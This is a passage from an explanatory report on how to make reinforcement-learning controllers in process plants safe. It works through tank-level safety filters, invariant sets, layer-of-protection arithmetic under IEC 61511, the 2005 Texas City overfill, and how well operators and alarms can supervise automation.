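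Water flow responds quickly to a new setpoint, changing within about five minutes, and air duct pressure responds even faster. The first problem with the Las Vegas software involved duct pressure. In a hospital, air pressure can also keep an infection from spreading between rooms, so a control error there is more serious. Focus on Energy excludes buildings that consist mainly of operating rooms, clean rooms or other spaces that depend on air pressure.

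A bad update to a cloud service could reach thousands of buildings on the same day, whereas a bad policy on the butadiene column affects only that column. Most of the buildings would only become stuffy or cold. But if they all turned their chillers on at once, the sudden demand could become a problem for the electricity grid, and a manual override in any one building would do little about it.

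## What output bounds and interlocks ensure, and what they leave open

A bad setpoint on a process plant can cause worse than discomfort, so the plant's owner needs to know how far a permitted command can push a level or pressure, and what would stop it from going further. No owner of a learned controller has published enough figures to calculate this for a real plant, but a calculation for a single tank illustrates the principle.

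### A tank with a limited outflow

Take a tank with a floor area of 10 m². Liquid normally enters at 10 m³/h from a unit upstream, and a policy sets the outflow. Whatever the policy requests, a separate program keeps the outflow between 8 and 12 m³/h. The level starts at 2.0 m, and a high-level trip closes the inlet valve at 2.6 m. The level h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / area

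Suppose the policy keeps commanding 8 m³/h, which is within the bounds. The tank gains 2 m³ an hour, so the level rises by 0.2 m an hour and reaches the trip level in three hours.

Suppose the policy works properly, but a fault upstream raises the inflow to 15 m³/h. With the outflow at its maximum of 12 m³/h, the tank still gains 3 m³ an hour and reaches the trip in two hours. With the outflow at 8 m³/h, it reaches the trip in 51 minutes. No permitted action prevents the trip, so the policy can only affect when it happens.

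Bounds on the outflow therefore do not bound the level, but for a given range of inflows they limit how fast it can change. If the inflow never exceeds 12 m³/h, the level cannot rise faster than 0.4 m an hour, so it takes at least an hour and a half to reach the trip point, whatever the policy does. Engineers can use this minimum time to decide where to set the alarm.

Bounds on the outflow and on its rate of change both involve trade-offs. An owner could allow outflows from 5 to 15 m³/h to cope with the larger inflow, but if the policy then stuck at 5, the level would reach the trip in 72 minutes at normal inflow. Limiting changes in outflow to 4 m³/h in an hour prevents a faulty policy from swinging the valve suddenly, but it also means a sound policy needs an hour to go from 8 to 12. If the inflow jumps to 12 at the start of that hour, the level rises by 0.2 m, which an immediate response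 would have prevented.

Bounding each variable separately can still permit an unsafe combination. In a distillation column, a high steam flow may be safe with plenty of reflux but unsafe with very little, even when both flows are within their bounds.

In the tank, the trip prevents an overflow if its sensor, logic and valve all work and there is room above 2.6 m for the liquid that enters while the valve closes. It also forces a shutdown, because the upstream unit has lost its outlet. If the policy is still stuck at 8 after the restart, the level starts rising again. The trip responds only to level, so it would not react to a policy that sent liquid of the wrong composition downstream.

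### Keeping the level away from the trip

The limit on the outflow has to depend on the level to keep the level in range. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that meeting a limit now does not ensure meeting it later, because in some permitted states a future violation is already unavoidable. Safety therefore requires a control invariant set, in which every state has at least one permitted action that keeps the next state in the set.

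For example, suppose the inflow can surge to 15 m³/h for up to an hour. Even at the maximum outflow of 12 m³/h, the level could rise by 0.3 m in that hour. A level of 2.4 m is below the trip but too high, because a surge starting there could take it to 2.7 m. The level has to be 2.3 m or lower when a surge begins, and afterwards the policy may need an hour and a half at normal inflow to bring it back down. If surges could last indefinitely, no invariant set would exist.

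A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if it would take the plant out of the set. Suppose engineers assume that the inflow never exceeds 12 m³/h, want the level to stay at or below 2.5 m, and let the policy act every 15 minutes. For an outflow u, the highest possible level at the next step is h + 0.25(12 − u)/10. Keeping this at or below 2.5 m requires

u ≥ 12 − 40(2.5 − h)

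Up to 2.4 m, this rule allows any outflow within the normal bounds. Above that, the minimum outflow rises to 10 m³/h at 2.45 m and 12 m³/h at 2.5 m. If the policy keeps requesting 8 m³/h while the inflow is 10 m³/h, the level rises to 2.4 m in two hours. The filter then opens the valve further, so the level settles at 2.45 m and the plant keeps running.

The tank rule is easy to derive because it involves one level and two flows. Schoellig and colleagues describe three general ways to build a filter:

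- **Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** works backwards from the forbidden states to find the largest safe set. It normally uses a grid, which grows quickly. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a million million.
- **A control barrier function** is a quantity b that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The filter limits how much b can fall in one step. If b = 2.5 − h and it can fall by at most half, the level can use up only half of the remaining distance to 2.5 m. Finding a suitable b for a complicated plant is difficult.
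- **A predictive safety filter** looks for a backup plan, meaning a series of permitted actions that leads to a known safe set without breaking a limit. It makes the smallest change to the policy's action that leaves such a plan available.

The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) follows its previous backup plan if it cannot find a new one. BCOOLER, the learned controller in the chiller-plant trials, also used predictions to discard actions, but it predicted only 15 minutes ahead and did not check that a safe action would remain available afterwards.

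All of these filters depend on a model of the plant, an assumed limit on disturbances, accurate measurements, and valves that respond to commands. If the inflow rises to 15 m³/h, the tank filter designed for 12 m³/h opens the valve fully, but the level still rises to the trip point. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) notes more generally that the filter "cannot provide a safe input" outside the states for which a backup plan exists.

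Such assumptions are often hard to justify on a plant. Wang, Chen and colleagues write in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) that engineers usually do not know the size and nature of the uncertainty beforehand, and that worst-case methods tend to be overly conservative. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the need for a model, and its test problems include a benchmark of four connected tanks with level limits.

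### Tests on process systems

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, tested an invariant set on a simulated reactor that produces heat. The policy had to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K by choosing a coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K. The set covered the whole range of allowed reactor temperatures but only some concentrations of the reacting chemical. If the concentration was too high, no permitted coolant temperature could keep the reactor within its limits for long, even if the reactor's temperature was currently acceptable.

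Twenty policies trained in the same way left the invariant set in an average of 8.42% of runs, with 10,000 runs per policy. The rate ranged from 0.02% for the best policy to 13.90% for the worst, so the training method alone was a poor predictor of how safe a particular policy would be.

The group then added a supervisor that predicted the next state before applying each action. If the predicted state fell outside the set, the supervisor immediately retrained the policy. If retraining did not help, it could take an action from a table of safe ones. With the supervisor, the policy they chose for this test kept the state inside the set in all 10,000 runs.

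The process again stayed within the set when the feed's temperature and concentration varied at random, as long as the supervisor checked each action against the worst disturbance. When the supervisor did not account for the worst disturbance, 28 runs left the set. The simulated disturbances came from the range the supervisor assumed, so the test could not show whether that range was realistic for a plant. Retraining during operation would also conflict with the Japanese guideline's advice to test updated versions, though a plant could avoid this conflict by relying on the table.

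Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, build the safety margin into training instead. They require that

P(every limit holds at every step) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted chance that a run breaks any limit. An expected-cost constraint like the one used for the coal boilers does not ensure this. Training uses limits stricter than the real ones by margins called backoffs. With a backoff of 5%, for example, a nitrate limit of 800 becomes 760. The program simulates 1,000 runs, calculates a statistical lower bound on the share that stay within the limits, adjusts the backoffs and retrains until the bound is close to the target.

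A test of this method used a simulated bioreactor in which microbes make a pigment. In one case, the program had the process equations but not the exact parameters. In the other, it learned a model from eight sample runs.

| Case | Target for runs within limits | Without backoffs | With backoffs | Final product, without and with backoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 and 0.163 |
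| Learned model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 and 0.153 |

The backoffs reduced the amount of product by about 2% in the first case and 11% in the second. Part of the higher output without them came from breaking the limits. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the simulator. If all of 1,000 simulated runs stayed within the limits, that would support, with 99% confidence, a claim that at least 99.5% of such runs do. The runs would not reveal the effects of a disturbance that the simulator leaves out.

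Wang and colleagues tested a predictive filter on a simulated process in which cells make an antibody. The most profitable operating point was exactly at a quality limit. In their introductory example, the average economic loss was 1.43 with an ordinary feedback controller and 1.06 with the filter added. An extra safety margin eliminated the quality violations but raised the loss to 1.28, because it kept the process too far from its most profitable point. Their full method, which adjusts the margin using plant data, reduced the average cost of violations by more than 60%. Since it reduced that cost rather than eliminating it, the method suits limits that are expensive to break but not limits that must never be broken.

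*DEPLOY-RL* tests whole policies before approving them. It counts a policy as safe if the policy fails in at most 5% of the test scenarios, and its guarantee allows a 10% chance of approving an unsafe one. In simulations of papermaking and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. The test may help a company choose between controllers, but its tolerances are far too loose for a safety function.

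All of these results come from simulation. As of October 2026, there was no known report of a production chemical plant running a learned policy with this kind of formal guarantee, although a company could have done so without publishing it.

### Multiplying the layers of protection

Plants usually justify their trips with a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often something starts a dangerous sequence, then multiplies by the probability that each protective layer fails to stop it:

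accidents per year = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose the control system lets the tank's level rise dangerously once in ten years, so f is 0.1. Suppose also that operators fail to respond to the high-level alarm in time on one occasion in ten, and that the trip fails on one demand in 100. The expected frequency of an overflow is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

If a policy causes the same problem once a year, the frequency of overflows rises to 0.001. The trip is as reliable as before, but overflows are ten times as likely. To compensate, the owner would need a trip that fails only once in 1,000 demands. The formula assumes that demands are rare. If the policy triggered the trip every week, the frequency of overflows would depend mainly on how often the trip broke down.

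Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. In the example, the alarm response and the trip both fail on one occasion in 1,000. Suppose a single maintenance error would disable both and is present 0.5% of the time. The combined probability of failure then rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, and overflows become about six times as frequent. A level sensor shared by the controller and the trip is worse still, because its failure can start the sequence as well as disable the trip.

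In 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield in England and caused a large explosion. A draft paper by UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, cites the recommendation that followed, which was that automatic overfill protection should be physically and electrically separate from the system that measures the tank's level. According to UKOPA, regulators who later reviewed a sample of companies' safety integrity level (SIL) assessments found some fundamental errors. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guidance document, devotes about 40 pages to applying layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to the overflow of one tank.

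### What a plant may assume about ordinary control

IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries, limits how much a plant can rely on conventional controllers too. According to Kenexis, a functional-safety consultancy, a company may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for its ordinary control system. That is about 0.088 failures a year, or one in 11 years, slightly below the figure in the tank example. A company that claims a lower rate must treat the control loop as a SIL 1 safety function.

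The limit is a minimum, and a plant has to justify whatever rate it uses. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* lists three acceptable kinds of support: experience with the system in a similar application, a reliability analysis, and data from industry databases. A new policy has almost none of the operating history that PID loops have, and a reliability analysis of its computer would not show how often the policy itself makes a bad decision.

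The standard also limits how much protection a company can credit to an ordinary control system. Kenexis says that such a layer can reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most, and that a company may count no more than two such layers in one accident scenario. If a control failure started the sequence, the company may count only one. A second DCS computer on standby does not count as redundancy, and it would make the same mistake as the first if it ran the same policy on the same measurements.

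Under these rules, the tank needs its trip whether a PID loop or a learned policy controls the outflow. In the calculation, replacing the PID loop with a policy mainly changes f, the number of dangerous control failures a year.

### What a clean record supports

Operating experience can help to estimate f, but rare failures take a long time to measure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in a time T is exp(−λT). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes this probability 5%:

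λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

| Time without an event | 95% upper bound on events per year |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 |
| 4 years | 0.75 |
| 34 years | 0.088 |

The first row matches the 35-day run of the butadiene column. Even if dangerous events occurred 31 times a year on average, one run in 20 of that length would be free of them. This figure is an upper bound and the true rate may be far lower, but the run cannot rule out a rate that would be unacceptable on a plant.

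Four years without an event is much better evidence, but the bound is still more than eight times the lowest rate a plant may assume under IEC 61511. Supporting that rate would take about 34 years without an event. A single event in the four years would raise the bound to about 1.2 events a year.

Even these bounds on the failure rate apply only if conditions stay the same. A retrained policy is strictly a new controller with no operating record, although engineers may have good reasons to expect it to behave similarly. New equipment, different feed or wider output bounds can also change the failure rate. The company must also have recorded every relevant event, and ENEOS Materials has not published a count of these events.

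Pooling records from many plants builds up experience faster. Thirty-four columns could provide 34 years of it in one year, but only if their policies, limits and operating conditions are similar enough to share a failure rate. A vendor's list of 100 controllers on different units does not meet that condition. The resulting bound on the failure rate also applies to the whole arrangement, including operators and output bounds, so the policy on its own could fail more often than the bound suggests.

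### Whether a guarantee would be worth the effort

Bloor and colleagues say that process plants typically need limits to hold at every time step, both in training and in use. A trip can enforce a limit at any moment, but only by stopping production. In the tank, the filter held the level steady at 2.45 m, where without it the plant shut down after three hours. Fewer trips also mean fewer demands on the protective equipment, which lowers the expected number of accidents.

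A filter can also allow wider output bounds. If the tank's outflow could range from 5 to 15 m³/h, a filter designed for inflows up to 15 could handle the surge that was too large for the narrower bounds. With normal inflow, a policy stuck at 5 would leave the level at about 2.38 m. Fixed bounds have to be conservative even when the level is low. Google accepted smaller energy savings for this reason when it restricted its data-centre controller. Wang and colleagues note that the best operating point for a process is often at or near a limit.

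Faults shared between layers are another argument for a guarantee. If one maintenance error disables both the alarm and the trip, neither is needed as long as the policy never approaches the limit. This benefit depends on the filter and the trip using separate measurements, because if they read the same instrument, its failure can disable both.

Plant owners can respond, with good reason, that they need the interlocks anyway, because a proof about the policy does not cover a burst pipe or a failed pump. Plants also run thousands of PID loops without proof that each one will always stay within its limits.

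Plant owners may lack a suitable model for a safety filter. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* notes that these filters need at least an approximate description of the process. ENEOS Materials turned to RL after model-based APC had failed on its column. A predictive safety filter solves an optimisation problem much like the one in model predictive control (MPC), so an owner with an accurate model might prefer to use MPC instead. Safety guarantees can also make a policy too cautious. In Bo and colleagues' tests, the policies trained for economic performance settled far from the most profitable safe operating point.

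This reply is convincing for rare, severe accidents, where the trip has to work whatever controls the plant, but less so as a reason to accept frequent trips. A filter only has to predict whether the plant will stay within its limits, which often takes a simpler model than finding the most profitable settings. A balance of the flows in and out may be enough for a tank level, but reactions and gradual fouling are much harder to predict. An owner could therefore start with filters on a few levels and pressures, without proving anything about the whole plant. Whether the filters would be worth their cost depends largely on how often the policy causes a trip, which the owners of the systems in use have not published.

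## How far operators and alarms can be relied on

The overflow calculation for the tank assumed that operators fail to respond to a high-level alarm one time in ten. That figure is realistic only if the alarm works and the operator can tell what is wrong. In an accident that involved no learned controller, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower for more than three hours on 23 March 2005 without realising it. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

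### The overfilled tower at Texas City

The tower was 52 m tall and separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the events from control-system records, interviews and instrument tests. According to its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the night shift began a start-up by pumping in liquid until the level reading reached 99%, then stopped. The day shift resumed at 9:51 a.m., feeding in liquid at about 20,000 barrels a day. The valve that should have let heavy liquid out at the bottom stayed shut until 12:42 p.m. because the board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, believed the storage tanks were full.

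Operators relied on one level transmitter, which covered only a 1.5 m span near the foot of the tower. It sensed the buoyancy of a submerged body, which depends on the liquid's density as well as its depth. BP's data sheets gave the wrong density, so the calibration was wrong. Once the liquid had covered the instrument, further rises in level did not change the reading, but the reading fell as heating made the liquid less dense.

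| Time | Level on the operators' screen | Level CSB calculated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The tower had two high-level alarms. One used the same transmitter and came on at 3:09 a.m., when the reading passed 72%. It stayed on throughout the start-up, so it gave the day shift no new information. The other had its own switch but never sounded, probably because worn parts had jammed the switch. The board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. Nobody could check the level by eye, because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years.

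The written procedure called for a tower level of 50%, but operators usually kept it well above that. If the level fell too low, the furnace could lose its flow of liquid, and a trip would shut it down and end the start-up. This gave them a reason to run the tower fuller, although nothing on the tower would automatically cut off the feed or the heat at a high level.

The flow readings were a better clue. At 10:10 a.m. they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving at the bottom. Almost nothing was actually leaving, but even with the wrong outflow figure, the readings implied that the unit was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. BP had not taught its board operators why calculating it was important.

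At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew had seen this in earlier start-ups and blamed overheating, so they vented gas and reduced the fuel. The board operator also began opening the bottom valve, and liquid started to flow out at 12:59. Draining the tower was the right response, but by then it also helped cause an overflow, because the hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which made the tower's contents heat and expand faster. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top. The relief valves opened and sent it to a drum whose stack was open to the air, and the vapour exploded about six minutes later.

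The CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He ran three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady operation. The supervisor who knew the unit had left at 10:47 for a family emergency.

An earlier safety review had dismissed overfilling as not credible, citing the level transmitter and its alarm. But BP had not classified either as safety-critical, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years.

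If a learned policy had recommended keeping the bottom valve shut, the board operator would probably have approved, because both would have relied on the same false level reading. An output bound would normally allow the valve to close, and such a bound would not have helped. An independent high-level trip could have cut off the feed, but only if BP had not wired it to the jammed switch and had maintained it better than that switch.

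### How automation weakens the operator

The Texas City crew was at least controlling the tower by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when the automation fails.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an operator who has watched a good controller for years may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process is harder to control than usual. If the process starts to swing, they may not know whether the fault or their own correction caused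 it.

Operators need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who was not making the control decisions has to build up that knowledge after the alarm sounds.

Simply watching the screens is a poor safeguard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. At Texas City, nobody noticed that the second high-level alarm had failed, even though the level passed the alarm's setting during the night.

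A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If a column's heat exchanger slowly fouls, a policy can hold the temperature on target by opening the steam valve a little further each day. The fault doesn't show in the temperature until the valve is fully open, and the operator then takes over a column with no spare heating capacity. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movements, which here could mean an alarm on the valve position.

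Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, including some of pilots, and it does not measure how fast process operators lose their skills. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) later used case studies from three fields to identify where these problems persisted.

A policy can take away much of the practice operators get from manual control. At the butadiene column in Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the valves about 96 times a day. Those who worked there before 2022 can draw on that experience, but newer staff may have much less. Bainbridge raised the same concern about the automated plants of her time, where former manual operators were supervising.

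Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. An owner that has already built a simulator to train a policy could use it to train operators too. A simulator cannot prepare them for faults nobody knows about, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies.

### How many alarms one person can handle

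Alarm standards set targets for how often alarms should interrupt an operator. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives these figures for each operator console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
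| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |

An alarm flood typically begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target average alarm rate assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading start to recover.

The Safety Centre took these figures from the 2016 edition of the American standard ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, a British industry guide. Newer editions have since appeared. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the second edition of the corresponding international standard. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) announces a fourth edition of EEMUA 191. A plant should check its targets against the edition it follows.

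The time an operator needs to deal with an alarm varies with the alarm. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, gives the example of a high-level alarm on a tank with three inlets and three outlets. Any of the six flows could be wrong, alone or in combination, so an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. An alarm for a stopped pump takes much less time, because the operator only has to restart the pump or start the spare. Hollifield worked for a company that sells alarm-management services, but he also sat on the committee for the American standard.

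A plant can meet the target for average alarm rate and still have alarm floods. In one of Hollifield's examples, a plant averaged 138 alarms a day, which is within the target, but 118 of the week's alarms arrived in one 40-minute period and 134 in another of 30 minutes. By counting the alarms above ten in each ten-minute period, he estimates that the operator would probably have missed 182 alarms.

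These response times affect where engineers should set an alarm. Suppose the inflow to the tank in the earlier calculation rises to 15 m³/h while a faulty policy holds the outflow at 8 m³/h. The level then rises by 0.7 m an hour, or about 12 cm in ten minutes, so an alarm 10 cm below the trip would leave the operator less than nine minutes to respond. If the operator had to deal with three other alarms first, at ten minutes each, the full response would take 40 minutes and the alarm would have to be 47 cm below the trip, at 2.13 m. That is only 13 cm above the tank's normal level of 2.0 m, so small variations might set off the alarm repeatedly and add to the operator's load.

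A plant can meet its alarm-rate targets without the right alarms working. At Texas City, the tower's working high-level alarm came on once in ten hours, which would hardly affect the average alarm rate. It would not have counted as stale either, if the plant used the Safety Centre's example threshold of 24 hours.

### Experiments with computer advice

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested a system that advises operators in chemical-plant control rooms and is designed to adapt its help to the state of both the plant and the operator. It combines deep RL with dynamic influence diagrams, which represent decisions and their uncertain effects over time, and a hidden Markov model, which uses measurable signals to infer a condition that can't be observed directly. The study also used eye tracking.

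In the scenarios tested, the system reduced operators' perceived workload and improved their situational awareness. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that operators would catch a bad recommendation. Operators might even feel less busy because they had stopped checking the advice. A direct test would include some wrong recommendations without warning the operators, then count how many of those they accepted and how many good ones they refused.

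Bainbridge describes older experiments on computer assistance that had mixed results. In a study by Ephrath, the system performed worse with assistance because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests that assistance is most useful when people are busy. Yet Sinaiko observed that people tended to leave the work to a computer when their load was light and to override it when their load was heavy and they had the least time to check whether overriding it was right.

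### Approving each move or supervising the loop

If an operator is distracted in advisory mode, the plant stays at its last settings. In closed-loop mode, the policy keeps acting, and the operator has to notice a problem before the plant reaches a limit. Requiring approval therefore usually gives the operator more time to stop a harmful move. It gives less protection when the danger comes from failing to act, as it did with the closed valve at Texas City. If a policy recommends no change, the operator has no move to reject and must think of the missing action without help.

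Approval takes steady work. If an operator spent two minutes on each review and each column needed four reviews an hour, one column would take about 13% of the operator's time, and eight would need 64 minutes of attention every hour. This kind of workload led operators at Google's data centres to ask that the AI system control the equipment directly.

Supervision takes little effort until something goes wrong, so it is tempting to give each person more units. The companies behind the Yokkaichi system hoped to need fewer people on round-the-clock shifts. Smaller shifts save money in normal operation but leave fewer people to take over in an upset. BP had reduced its operating staff for years before the Texas City accident, yet in 2004 the refinery's managers still chose to rely on people and procedures rather than new equipment.

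Approving a controller's moves keeps an operator more involved in the process than supervising does, but it exercises only part of the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge says that people following advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in working them out. She adds that a machine could do the job more reliably if the operator only copies the computer's values.

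Approval is harder still because bad advice is rare. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, and an operator refuses 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator would refuse about 51, and on average fewer than one of those refusals would be justified. Since almost every refusal would look like a mistake afterwards, operators would have a strong reason to refuse less often.

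A policy is hardest to check when it makes moves no person would make. During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, such moves led operators to phone and ask whether they could stop the AI. If approvers refused everything unfamiliar, the policy could do little that they would not have done themselves, but if they accepted everything, their approval would be no safeguard. Japan's guideline can require less of a policy when a person confirms its decisions, but this makes sense only if that person can recognise a harmful decision.

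Bainbridge calls it "impossible" for an operator to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than a person. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She says that if people must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A neural-network policy does not meet that requirement, because it does not calculate in steps an operator would recognise.

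Operators can check the effects of a move without understanding the reason for it. A screen could show the level a simulator predicts for the next hour, and an alarm could sound if the measured level differed from the prediction. Comparing the flows in and out would provide a separate check if the level sensor failed. Both checks work in either mode, but in closed-loop mode they detect trouble only after the policy has acted.

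### Whether learned control removes more error than it adds

Supporters of learned control can reply that this compares the policy with an ideal operator. Real operators get tired, misunderstand instructions and lose track of what the previous shift did, as happened at Texas City. A policy has none of these weaknesses and can compare every flow reading at every step.

The CSB accident report cites an industry ranking in which procedures are the least reliable safeguard, because they depend on people making correct and timely decisions while busy or tired. It also cites a review of 15 years of operations at Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP. The review found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation. Operators do more by hand during start-ups, so human error is one possible explanation, but start-ups also put equipment through unusual conditions.

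This evidence has little bearing on learned control. The ranking puts emergency shutdown systems above procedures, which supports adding a high-level trip but not necessarily a more capable controller. The learned controllers in use mainly adjust plants that are already running, so they would not prevent many start-up errors. A policy trained to rely on the Texas City transmitter could have made the same mistake as the crew. A simple program that subtracted one flow from another could have revealed the problem without any learning.

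Automation also shifts some errors from operators to designers. Bainbridge says that designers' mistakes can be a major source of operating problems, but that people who have collected data on them are reluctant to publish because the figures are hard to interpret. In a learned controller, an error in the reward or a badly chosen sensor can affect every decision the policy makes.

A policy that makes fewer mistakes than people can still leave a plant less safe if operators get worse at correcting them. Suppose that under manual control the level rises dangerously once every ten years, and operators correct nine out of ten of these rises before the trip has to act. The trip then faces 0.01 demands a year. If a policy halves the number of dangerous rises but operators who are out of practice correct only six in ten, the demands double to 0.02 a year. To find out whether this happens at a real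 plant, the owner would have to record how often operators correct a problem, as well as how often one begins.
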